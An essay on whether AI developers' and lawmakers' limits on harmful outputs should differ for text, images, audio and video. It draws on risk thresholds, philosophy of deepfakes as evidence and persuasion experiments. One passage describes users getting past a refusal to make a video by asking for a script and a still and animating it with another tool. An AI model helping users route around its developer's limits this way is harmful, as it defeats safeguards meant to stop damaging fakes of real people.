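# Should limits on harmful AI outputs differ for text, images, audio and video?

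## What a harm threshold is and how the medium could matter

Generative AI systems produce text, still images, audio and video, and much of what people ask for could be produced in any of these forms. Because some outputs do harm, developers refuse certain requests and lawmakers forbid certain outputs. Both already set some limits by medium, so a request for a video can be refused even when the same content would be allowed as text. People disagree about whether limits should differ in this way, partly because they disagree about facts, such as whether people believe a video more readily than a written report, and partly because they use the same words for different things.

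The medium is the form an output takes: text, still image, audio or video. A harm threshold is the level of expected harm above which a developer refuses or restricts an output, or a lawmaker makes it unlawful.

Someone might ask an AI system for a scene in which a real, named politician accepts a bribe, though this never happened. The system could present the same accusation as a paragraph in the style of a news report, a cartoon, a photorealistic image of an envelope changing hands, an audio clip of the politician's cloned voice haggling over the sum, or a video with sound.

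The cartoon and the photorealistic image share a medium but differ in photorealism, the degree to which an image or video looks as if a camera had recorded it. A cloned voice can't be photorealistic, but it can pass for a phone recording, so people usually use "realism" more broadly to mean how closely an output resembles a genuine recording of any kind.

Evidence strength is separate from photorealism. It is how far an output, if genuine, would support the claim it accompanies. A highly photorealistic picture of the politician shaking a builder's hand hardly supports a charge of bribery, whereas a crackling audio clip of the politician naming a price would come close to proving it.

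Credibility is how far an audience believes that what an output shows or describes really happened. Persuasion is a change in the audience's attitudes or intended behaviour, and it can occur without that belief. For example, a voter may know that a cartoon about a politician is made up and still trust the politician a little less afterwards.

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that appears to be an authentic record of a real person, place or event. The image, voice recording and video of the bribe are deepfakes, but the cartoon and the paragraph are not, even if the paragraph fools people. The definition in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, likewise covers image, audio and video that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", and leaves out text.

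### One threshold, different strictness

Someone who wants AI companies to be stricter about video could mean either of two things. They could want a lower threshold for video, so that society tolerates less expected harm from a video than from a paragraph. Or they could want the same threshold for every medium and expect videos to cross it more often because their expected harm is higher. In the second case, only strictness, meaning how much a developer refuses in practice, differs between media.

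The two are easy to confuse, and OpenAI's explanation of its Sora policies could be read either way. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), a post about a video app it has since withdrawn, OpenAI said it had made its policies stricter than those for image generation because Sora was more realistic and added motion and audio.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. The AI Act likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Other industries have long set such limits as numbers. The paper cites US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

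The expected harm from a single request to an AI system is the chance that someone misuses the output, times the chance that the misuse works, times the severity of the result. The example below uses invented numbers, with severity set at 100 on an arbitrary scale and the limit on expected harm set at 2.

| Output | Chance of misuse | Chance that the misuse works | Severity | Expected harm | Against a limit of 2 |
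| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News paragraph | 0.02 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.80 | allowed |
| Video | 0.05 | 0.42 | 100 | 2.10 | refused |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.04 | allowed |

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message and choosing the best way to respond to all of them. With the figures above, 20 of 1,000 people who ask for the bribe paragraph misuse it and 8 succeed, while 50 of 1,000 who ask for the video misuse it and 21 succeed. For the cartoon, the expected number of successes is below one. The severity of the harm matters as much as the number of people who cause it. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could do harm with them, and to carry out others even if most people asking have bad intentions,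 because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

In the table, the video exceeds the limit mainly because its chance of misuse is two and a half times as high as the paragraph's. This rests on the invented assumption that people who want to frame a politician ask for a video more often than people with harmless purposes do. People's tendency to believe videos adds little, since the chance that the misuse works is 0.42 for the video and 0.40 for the paragraph. If the video had the paragraph's misuse rate, its expected harm would be 0.84, well inside the limit. The cartoon is misused as often as the paragraph, but the misuse rarely works because almost nobody falls for it.

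The claim that video is more dangerous can be true for different reasons, and each needs its own evidence. For example, an experiment on belief can help estimate the chance that a misuse works, but not who asks for videos or what they do with them.

So far, the same threshold has applied to both the paragraph and the video. Suppose the expected harm is 0.80 for the paragraph and 0.84 for the video, and a developer produces the paragraph but refuses the video. That developer is applying a lower threshold to video and needs a reason that the calculation doesn't already include. Citing the fact that people believe videos would count it twice, because it is already part of the expected harm.

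There can be reasons to set different limits for the same expected harm. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for places with particularly vulnerable groups, such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues cite this as a case where an ethical principle other than total welfare shapes the limit. In their account, benefits also count when someone sets the limit. If a cartoon of a bribe has more value as political speech than a fake recording of one, that could justify tolerating more expected harm from cartoons. Caution might also justify a stricter limit for a medium whose effects nobody has measured well. However, Koessler and colleagues also argue that limits in common units can be set at the same level for different risks, which keeps safety effort consistent. If media are just different ways of causing the same damage, that argument applies to them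 too.

A lower limit is not always stricter, though, because it may cover fewer dangers. The US aerospace industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast in a rocket launch. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which hardly changed the total. A regulator who set a separate, lower limit on the total harm from AI video might likewise only be splitting an overall limit into parts without tightening it.

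The table also leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI organisations rely on marginal risk, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and that developers choose different baselines. Using marginal risk could greatly change comparisons between media. Anyone can type a false paragraph about a bribe. If nine in ten of the harmful paragraphs would exist without the AI system, the system adds 0.08 of expected harm rather than 0.80. Few people could stage a convincing video of a politician by themselves, so the reduction is smaller for video, at least until other tools that can make one are widely available.

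The inputs are guesses. Had the developer put the video's misuse rate at 4 per cent instead of 5, expected harm would have been 1.68 and the developer would have allowed the video. Koessler and colleagues regard risk estimates for advanced AI as still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set limits on a model's capabilities, which are easier to measure. A rule about media can serve the same purpose. A developer can tell whether a file is a video without estimating anything, so one who believes in a single threshold might still write separate rules for video as a convenient stand-in for it.

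### Four routes to harm

Whether the medium changes expected harm depends on how the harm comes about. Four routes cover most of the cases.

Usable information is content that helps someone cause harm, such as instructions for making a dangerous gas at home. The danger depends on whether the instructions work. Reading them aloud or setting them over a film changes little, except where people can learn something from a demonstration that they can't learn from a description.

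False evidence is an output that people or identity-checking systems take as proof of something untrue. Examples include the bribe recording and a cloned voice that authorises a bank transfer. The harm from false evidence depends mostly on evidence strength and credibility, which is why realistic media attract suspicion. But text can be false evidence too, such as a forged email or an invented medical study. Convincing fakes also have a side effect that can't be measured by assessing a single request. Once they are common, a politician who really did take a bribe can dismiss a genuine recording of it as AI-made. This advantage is called the liar's dividend.

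An image can injure the person it depicts without deceiving anyone. The clearest case is non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) point out in *Moderating Synthetic Content* that such images can be used to harass someone, and can do serious psychological and reputational damage, even when everybody knows they are fake. Images can also harm groups. One of the paper's examples is an AI-made picture of a city under explosions shaped like a Star of David, and it notes that even a cartoon version could denigrate its target.

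Effects on the viewer or user are harms to whoever sees, hears or talks to the output: distress at graphic violence, dependence on a chatbot, or persuasion by illegitimate means. The more lifelike medium is not always rated riskier. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI rated that model's persuasiveness against thresholds it had registered in advance, and found voice to be low risk and text just inside medium. The AI text interventions were more persuasive than articles by professional human writers in three cases out of twelve. In a study of more than 3,800 people, the AI audio clips shifted opinion 78 per cent as much as human ones. OpenAI changed its method between the two studies and the model is now old, so the result is weak evidence about text and voice in general.

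Imagining a clear "made with AI" label helps distinguish the ways an output can cause harm. On a fake video of someone taking a bribe, the label removes much of the harm, since what remains is closer to satire or a failed hoax. Fisher and colleagues argue that labeling an intimate deepfake does not make sharing it acceptable. Labeling working instructions for a poison does not reduce the harm they can cause. With text, the label may give some readers a reason to believe a claim, because developers train language models to give true answers much of the time.

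The route also changes what the numbers in the table mean. On the false-evidence route, a misuse works when people believe the output, so the bribe cartoon has a 0.02 chance of working. If the drawing instead showed the politician naked and was meant to humiliate, the misuse would work once the right people had seen it. With a 0.50 chance of that, again an invented figure, the drawing's expected harm would rise from 0.04 to 1.0, more than that of the news paragraph. Severity may differ as well.

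Experts also think the threat from each medium depends on context. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 54 experts for *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*. On average, the experts rated video the most threatening medium in politics, text in health and audio in finance. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ordering is only suggestive.

### Four positions

A developer or lawmaker could judge by topic alone, and would then allow or refuse all five versions of the bribe scene. Anthropic's absolute ban on generating child sexual abuse material is close to a topic rule, since it makes no exception for any medium. People can't get around a topic rule by switching format, and such a rule seems about right for usable information. For the bribe scene, it forces an awkward choice between refusing political cartoons and permitting fake recordings.

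Judging by medium means having one set of rules for text, another for images, and so on. Such rules are easy to state and check, but they put a cartoon in the same class as a photorealistic image and can miss a lot of harmful content. For example, Meta, the owner of Facebook, used to have a rule on manipulated media that covered only AI-made video of people saying things they had not said. In 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a clip of President Biden that somebody had looped, without AI, so that he seemed to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The clip did not break the rule, and the Board agreed that it could stay up, but it called the rule incoherent and told Meta to extend it to audio and to define the harms it wanted to prevent.

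A rule based on realism groups photorealistic images, voice recordings and videos together and excludes cartoons. Meta later moved in this direction. Its revised policy allows a label on "a photorealistic image or video, or realistic-sounding audio" where the risk of deceiving the public on an important matter is particularly high. A realism rule closely matches the harm that comes from false evidence. It is less useful to someone humiliated in a drawing, and it doesn't cover a forged written news report.

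The remaining position is to work out how an output would do damage, then judge it by whichever property matters on that route to harm. Fisher and colleagues argue for something close to this. They want platforms to apply the same rules to all content according to the harm it risks, whatever technology produced it. Under this approach, reviewers would ask whether the bribe video could pass as evidence, and they would ask the same about the paragraph if it carried a real newspaper's name. The drawback is that the approach relies on judgement. Somebody has to predict uses and effects for each kind of request, and two careful reviewers may well disagree.

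People can combine these positions. A developer might accept that limits should depend on the route to harm and still use realism as the everyday test, because a reviewer can assess realism in seconds. The disagreement is then about how often the test gives the wrong answer and whom those errors affect.

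## Philosophical arguments about recordings, descriptions and realism

Realism makes sense as an everyday test only if people have a reason to treat a recording differently from a description. Philosophers have offered several reasons, some of them decades before AI could make a convincing recording. These reasons don't all support the same rule.

### What a camera adds

Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, argued that photographs are transparent, meaning that someone who looks at a photograph of a dead ancestor literally sees the ancestor, much as an astronomer sees a planet through a telescope. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), explain his reasons but reject his conclusion. On Walton's account, a photograph depends on the scene in front of the camera, so if the ancestor had been smiling, the picture would have looked different. A good portrait may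 also depend on its subject, but only through the painter's beliefs.

In a case of alleged bribery, a witness who wrongly thinks that a politician took an envelope will describe or draw one, but a camera pointed at the scene records an envelope only if there was one.

*Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton's reply to a critic, takes up the objection that footprints and seismograph traces are also made mechanically, yet nobody sees a burglar through a footprint. Whether or not this defeats the claim that we see things through photographs, it helps separate evidence from lifelikeness. A footprint can be excellent evidence because of how it was made, even though it looks nothing like the person who left it. By that standard, a blurred snapshot of the politician has evidential value that a flawless AI-made image lacks, because no scene in the world determined how the AI image would look.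 Photorealism is normally a sign that a camera was there, but AI can produce photorealistic images without one.

Cohen and Meskin don't think anyone literally sees an object through a photograph. An object's image in a mirror changes as you move relative to the object, but a photograph stays the same when you carry it across the room. A photograph therefore carries information about how things looked but not about where they are in relation to the viewer.

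Cohen and Meskin also ask why people accept photographs as evidence but not portraits that happen to be accurate. They argue that viewers sort pictures into familiar types and trust some types more than others. People believe that photographs generally show how things looked, but they group an accurate portrait with other paintings, many of which are inaccurate. Some drawings are trusted as much as photographs. The paper gives the example of bird illustrations, which birdwatchers rely on without worrying that a person drew them. Cohen and Meskin conclude that the special standing of photographs is an accident of history and psychology.

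### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most knowledge of public events comes from testimony, meaning other people's word. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings keep testimony honest, sometimes by exposing a particular lie. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, since he only heard it through his own body, but he soon had to resign.

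Rini thinks recordings have a less obvious but more important effect. People who talk about a public event know that somebody may have filmed it, so they have a reason to tell the truth even if no recording turns up.

Her main fear is that, after a few public disputes over whether recordings are genuine, people will treat every recording as just one more person's word. A recording would then have the standing of a painting, which is only as reliable as the painter, and couldn't settle a dispute between witnesses. She worries less that people will believe deepfakes.

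Rini acknowledges that Photoshop has existed for decades without causing anything like this. She replies that moving recordings grip people more than stills do, and that machine learning can produce fakes quickly, in bulk and to order. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles. The videos settled the matter because nobody thought anyone could fake both so quickly.

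She also suggests that photographs remained credible after Photoshop because people could check them against video. When a photograph from 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist went looking for footage. This is a reason to protect video more than still images, even when they are equally realistic, because people who doubt a video have nothing better to check it against. But this reason holds only as long as people trust video more than photographs.

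### Fallis's account, worked in odds

Rini describes recordings as dropping from one category of evidence into another. Fallis (2021), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, treats the loss as a matter of degree, arguing that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the idea with Fallis's comparison to snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright bands, while some king snakes have very similar bands but no venom. The more of these king snakes there are, the less a predator can learn from the bands, even though coral snakes themselves have not changed.

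The strength of a signal as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the signal is when the claim is true than when it is false. Your new odds for the claim are your earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that the politician took the bribe, or odds of 1 to 19, and then you receive one of the following signals. The ratios are invented.

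| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of the bribe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording, when fakes are rare | 100 | 100 to 19 | about 84% |
| Recording, when fakes are common | 3 | 3 to 19 | about 14% |
| Text report | 2 | 2 to 19 | about 10% |

Suppose 1,000 politicians are suspected of taking bribes, and 50 of them did. At first, a recording that appears to show a bribe surfaces for one in ten of the guilty and one in 1,000 of the innocent, which makes five genuine recordings and about one fake. If fakes then spread until one in 30 of the innocent faces a recording, there are still five genuine recordings but about 32 fakes.

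In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis predicted that once deepfakes were cheap and easy, videos would prove no more than drawings. The example comes close to this, as the recording's lead over the text report shrinks from more than 70 percentage points to about 4.

One argument for stricter limits on video is that people believe it. As fakes spread, this argument gets weaker if viewers adjust and stronger if they don't, because viewers who don't adjust will still be 84 per cent confident in accusations that warrant only 14 per cent confidence.

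The spread of fakes also makes genuine recordings less convincing, and this effect does support treating video as special. A genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe used to raise a careful viewer's estimate of the probability of guilt to 84 per cent, but now raises it only to 14. A written report raises the estimate to 10 per cent, so even if written reports became worthless as evidence, it would only fall back to the initial 5.

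A single ratio for all video is too crude, though. Harris argues that a piece of evidence is weaker when convincing, relevant fakes of it are more likely to exist, which depends on people's motives as well as their ability to make them. People have more reason to fake a politician saying a slur than a platitude, so a clip of the platitude remains good evidence. For similar reasons, he doubts that the huge number of pornographic deepfakes makes a video of a speech much weaker evidence. How far anyone should believe a recording therefore depends partly on its topic, even when the realism is the same.

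Matthews (2023) goes further in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, using a stricter idea of knowledge to argue that someone who watches only genuine videos might still not know what happened, if they could easily have come across one sophisticated fake. Matthews may be right about the word "knowledge", but expected harm depends on the probabilities, and a single fake among thousands of genuine recordings hardly changes the ratio in the odds calculation.

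### Did people ever trust the camera?

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that Rini has misdescribed what deepfakes threaten. On his account, people who learn from a recording have always relied on a social practice as well as the camera. That practice includes norms for making, editing and publishing recordings, and penalties for breaking those norms. He compares this to trusting a thermometer, which means trusting whoever designed and maintained it.

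The history supports him, at least for photographs. In 1869, after a man sold "spirit photographs" made by double exposure, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph again. After the Paris Commune of 1871, Eugène Appert used actors to stage the Commune's atrocities and pasted the communards' heads onto the actors' bodies. A writer on newspaper photography claimed in 1884 that papers altered every photograph to some extent. Reporters also invented details. By the late 1890s journalists had stopped treating "faking" as a technique and come to see it as a professional disgrace, and news photographers later did the same.

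Habgood-Coote calls the change that Fallis describes "merely quantitative", and thinks it doesn't support the fear that people are losing touch with a common reality. But in the example, this change makes a probable bribe improbable, which is enough to alter what a voter or a prosecutor does, whatever category of knowledge recordings belong to. If earlier manipulation meant that the ratio was never above 20, the probability fell from 51 per cent rather than 84, but a fall to 14 is still large.

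His claim about social practices is better because it explains where the ratio comes from. Suppose fakes are common, and a newspaper's checks let through nine in ten genuine recordings but only one in 30 fakes. Among the recordings it publishes, the ratio rises from 3 to 81 and the probability of the bribe returns to 81 per cent, even though fakes are as easy to make as before. If the newspaper checks written accusations equally well, their ratio rises from 2 to 54 and the probability is 74 per cent, so a written accusation it publishes is much better evidence than a video from a stranger.

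This only helps people who get their recordings from the newspaper. Someone who sees the clip in a group chat is still at 14 per cent. Penalties for fakery deter professionals, who have reputations to lose, but not anonymous accounts. Harris, who also recommends trusted channels, points out that people who stick to them miss true things published elsewhere. On the historical point, Rini replies that people did manage without recordings, but nobody alive today has had any practice at it.

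Habgood-Coote also argued that deepfakes were poor and that good ones took a lot of skill, but this part of his case is out of date. His example of a poor one was a 2022 deepfake of Ukraine's president whose head sat off-centre on its neck.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, also reply to Fallis, accepting that there will be more fakes but denying that this matters much. They note that animal signals stay reliable despite mimics when faking is difficult, when others punish cheats, or when sender and receiver want the same thing. A signal can even be worth following when most instances are false. Bees benefit from visiting flowers that might hold pollen, as long as an empty flower wastes little of their time and energy. Similarly, a reporter can usefully spend an afternoon checking a clip with a 14 per cent chance of being genuine, but a bank clerk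 should not transfer money on those odds. The harm from a lower proportion of genuine recordings therefore depends on what people do before they check. Easily made deepfakes also remove one of the safeguards the argument relies on, the difficulty of faking.

### The argument for realism over topic

The philosophers' accounts suggest a short argument for judging outputs by realism instead of by topic:

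1. An output does harm when people take it as real.
2. Realism causes people to take an output as real.
3. So strictness should follow realism, whatever the topic.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. An output's topic still matters because it affects how much harm a false belief does. A photorealistic video of a politician eating a sandwich, for example, may fool everybody without hurting anyone. At most, the premises support stricter limits on the more realistic of two outputs that make the same claim.

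**Dangerous instructions.** Premise 1 is false for instructions on how to make a poisonous gas, because they do harm only if they work, and premise 2 is irrelevant to the danger. A developer who followed the conclusion would provide a typed list of quantities but refuse to produce a realistic film scene in which an actor stirs an unnamed substance.

**Intimate images that everyone knows are fake.** Premise 1 fails here too. Rini quotes a Reddit user who wanted a fake gay sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, and wrote that "everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done". Habgood-Coote argues that pornographic deepfakes of famous women do harm without convincing anyone they are genuine, because they spread the idea that women's faces and bodies are interchangeable. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) describe several wrongs to the person depicted,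 including "virtual domination". Premise 2 could be true of these images without explaining the harm. Greater realism may well make them more hurtful, but not by making people believe them.

**Forged documents with no photograph.** A forged bank letter fits premise 1, since it works only if the reader takes it as real, but it doesn't fit premise 2. Nothing in the letter looks as if a camera recorded it, and people accept it because it has the right letterhead and tone. Counterfeit money, which Harris also discusses, doesn't depict an event.

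Premise 2 is doubtful even for pictures. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that whether people believe visual misinformation does not necessarily depend on its technical quality. Rini recounts, for example, that in 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies that two girls had drawn on card and posed outdoors. He had considered that possibility and dismissed it, partly because people assured him that one of the girls had a frank nature. Experiments can measure how much realism adds, but realism is clearly not the only reason people believe a picture.

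### Three things that "realism" can mean

The argument seems stronger than it is partly because "realism" can refer to any of three properties. An output may look or sound as if a camera or microphone had recorded it. It may have the form of evidence that its audience trusts to settle the question. Or it may show an identifiable person, by face, voice or some other likeness. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

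| Output | Looks recorded | Form of trusted evidence | Identifiable person | How it does harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photorealistic picture of a dragon | yes | no | no | hardly at all |
| Forged letter from a bank | no | yes | no | deceives the reader |
| Cartoon of a named politician naked | no | no | yes | humiliates the politician |
| Intimate deepfake with a clear "fake" label | yes | no | yes | injures the person shown |
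| Cloned voice of a politician naming a price | yes | yes | yes | deceives listeners and injures the politician |
| Typed recipe for a poisonous gas | no | no | no | works when someone follows it |

Whether something looks recorded is the easiest of the three to check, but it can be a poor predictor of deception, as the dragon and the bank letter show. Having the form of trusted evidence is a much better predictor, almost by definition, but that form changes with the audience and the period. If Cohen and Meskin are right that the standing of photographs is a historical accident, a rule that covers only what looks like a photograph will miss whatever people trust next. Rini imagined a politician giving an interview over a live video call, and the politician's staff later insisting that the caller was an impostor using a real-time deepfake.

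The presence of an identifiable person matters most when the harm is to that person, and a drawing can be enough to identify someone. But showing an identifiable person can't by itself justify limiting an output, since nearly every political cartoon does so.

The gas recipe has none of the three properties, so no version of the realism argument can replace a topic rule for dangerous instructions. A narrower argument still holds for outputs that work by deceiving people. If two outputs make the same damaging claim, a developer has reason to be stricter with the one that looks more like what the audience accepts as proof, which will often be the video but can be the letter.

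### The case for ignoring the medium

Under medium-neutral rules, a reviewer asks the same questions about a paragraph, a drawing, a voice clip and a film. One reason to want such rules is consistency. Harris finds that fake news, fake science, doctored photographs and deepfakes threaten knowledge in broadly the same ways. It seems arbitrary for the law to help someone ruined by a fake video but not someone ruined by a forged newspaper report.

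But a consistent rule can treat the two differently. Suppose the rule is to refuse any output that would be strong evidence for a false and damaging accusation. As long as fakes are rare, this rule forbids the anonymous recording, which has a ratio of 100, but not the anonymous text report, which has a ratio of 2.

A more practical worry is that users will evade a limit on one medium by converting output from another. A user who can't get a video may ask for a script, then a photorealistic still, and animate the still with another tool. How much this matters depends on how hard the conversion is. Dangerous instructions are trivial to convert, because anyone can type out what a voice reads aloud, so a rule that covered only some media would be useless. In the bribe example, turning a paragraph into a convincing recording is difficult, so a developer whose model writes the paragraph but refuses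 the recording withholds something of value for as long as other tools can't do the conversion. Ease of conversion may also justify treating a photorealistic still almost as strictly as a video if the still is easy to animate, while continuing to allow the paragraph.

The argument from artistic freedom is that a story's medium is part of the work. A novelist can describe a president taking a bribe, and it is hard to see why a film-maker should need more permission to show it. Artists were manipulating photographs and film, and defending manipulation as art, long before computers. Georges Méliès used multiple exposures in a film of 1900 to play seven musicians at once, and Edward Steichen wrote in 1903 that every photograph is a fake from start to finish.

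Neutral rules only help the film-maker if they are about as permissive as the rules for text. If a developer applies the limits for video to everything, the film-maker gains nothing and the novelist and the cartoonist lose. Permissive neutral rules also carry a risk, because a realistic clip can lose the context that shows it is fiction. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party posted a deepfake of Trump urging Belgium to leave environmental treaties, and later said it had only meant to start a conversation. Rini reports that some commenters seem to have thought it was real. A reviewer who wants to protect films and satire could therefore judge a scene by how it would look as a ten-second clip with no title. Most fiction would pass, including much photorealistic fiction. A shaky phone video of a real politician accepting an envelope would fail, even if it came from a very good film.

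## Experiments that put the same message into different media

Researchers can measure the effect of a medium by giving different people the same message in different forms and comparing their reactions. The experiments that measure both credibility and persuasion suggest that a medium can make a message more credible without making it much more persuasive.

### Genuine clips and their transcripts

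*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two survey experiments with 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 political advertisements. The second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19, ranging from a hand-washing demonstration to Donald Trump discussing testing rates. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or get no information.

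Participants then answered separate questions about credibility and persuasion. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for example, they said how sure they were that Sanders had actually said this and how much they agreed that college should be free. The table gives video's advantage over the transcript in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

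| Outcome | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Importance of the topic | 0.04 | not measured |

If the answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 58 per cent chance that a randomly chosen viewer is more certain than a randomly chosen reader that the event happened. If the medium made no difference, the chance would be 50 per cent. For agreement with the message, the figure is about 53 per cent. Video's advantage was therefore about a third as large for attitudes and intended behaviour as for belief.

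This gap between belief and persuasion appeared across all 72 messages, and the largest estimated effect on attitudes was smaller than the smallest effect on belief. The gap also varied little with people's age, party or knowledge of politics.

Reading a transcript changed attitudes slightly compared with seeing nothing, by 0.07 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.14 for the Covid-19 clips. Watching the video instead of reading the transcript added about as much again. A transcript is a dull way to make a written case, and Wittenberg and colleagues think an article or opinion piece might persuade more. If so, their experiments overstate how much video adds.

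Suppose the same credibility gap applied to the invented bribe scene, where 40 per cent of people believe the news paragraph. With an increase of 0.27 standard deviations, about 51 per cent would believe the video. If people misused both equally often, expected harm would rise from 0.80 for the paragraph to 1.02 for the video, still well below the limit of 2. A credibility advantage of this size changes a developer's decision only when an output is already close to the limit.

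However, all of the clips were genuine, so the people who trusted the video more were also more accurate. The researchers left open whether people would also trust fakes more on video.

### Fabricated scandals

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) worked with industry partners and a professional actor to invent a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Participants saw a Facebook-like feed of real stories about the candidates. Some feeds also contained the scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip, text or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack advertisement against Warren or nothing extra.

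According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42 per cent of the people who got it, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent. The two experiments had 5,724 participants. If the researchers divided them evenly between six versions of the feed, each version had about 950 people, and the margin of error on the difference between any two would be four or five percentage points. So the experiment could have missed a small advantage for video, but probably not one of ten points, which is roughly what you would expect from the gap for genuine clips.

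Video wasn't clearly more persuasive either. It made people feel slightly worse about Warren than the audio and text did, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the video and the attack advertisement. People aged 65 or over were just as good as younger people at recognising the fake news but reacted more strongly to it, another case in which attitudes differed without a matching difference in belief.

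The paper came out in 2025 but uses data collected in the autumn of 2020. Deepfakes have improved enormously since then, so the result supports the claim that text can be very deceptive more strongly than the claim that video can't be even more deceptive.

In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could, using tools he found online. The fake stories were damaging but plausible inventions about Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Each of the 443 participants saw one fake story between two true ones and said after each whether they remembered the event.

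Claims to remember the fake event are a measure of false memory, because the event never happened. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 per cent of people claimed to remember it after reading about it, 14 per cent after an audio or video deepfake, and 25 per cent after a better deepfake that the student had made with a paid service.

The results for voting were much less consistent. The paid-service deepfake of Harris reduced people's willingness to vote for him by 23 per cent, while the audio alone reduced it by 31 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 20 per cent.) The fakes about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text.

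That conclusion is fair for the study as a whole, but the false-memory figures rise fourfold with realism. The groups were small, though. If the researchers split the participants evenly between four formats, 6 per cent is only six or seven people. When they later asked people directly, more than three quarters identified the fake story as fake, so some of the false memories may have been fragile.

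An earlier experiment led by Murphy found no such rise. After watching deepfaked clips of film remakes that never existed, nearly half of the participants claimed to remember the remakes, but written descriptions created false memories just as well, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*.

*Seeing is believing* (Sundar, Molina and Cho, 2021), a study of fake news on messaging apps, reports the clearest result in video's favour. People found three false stories more credible as videos than as text or as audio of somebody reading the text aloud. Wittenberg and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect an advantage for video, and their own belief figures are in the same direction.

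### Why the results differ

One likely reason is the quality of the fakes. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in three studies that distortions in a video, including flaws left by deepfake software, can make it less credible. A mediocre deepfake may therefore gain some credibility from being a video but lose it through flaws that text can't have, such as an odd mouth or a flat voice, and end up only as credible as the text. That would explain why genuine clips beat their transcripts while the Warren deepfake did not, and why the paid service did better than the free tools in Ireland.

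If this is right, results from 2020 underestimate what a good fake can do now, because today's video generators leave fewer flaws. Newer experiments use better material but often test a different question. For example, *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) took 21 AI-generated videos from a pool made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney and paired each with human-made footage on the same topic. This design can show whether people tell the two kinds of video apart and want to share them, but not whether the videos are more credible than a written version. Repeating the Warren experiment with fakes of this quality would be more informative than reanalysing the old data.

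Plausibility seems to matter more than the medium. In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked the same participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21 per cent recognised a short clip in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 per cent recognised one in which Trump announces his resignation before the election. That gap is 68 percentage points, whereas the largest gap between media in the Warren experiment was two. The clips also differed in technical quality and content, so the whole gap can't be attributed to plausibility alone.

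Lucas takes this to mean that deepfakes of more controversial events are less credible, which limits their power to cause a scandal. That is reassuring about the bribe video, which shows something shocking, but less reassuring about a fake in which an election official calmly gives the wrong closing time for polling stations, because the false statement is boring and easy to act on.

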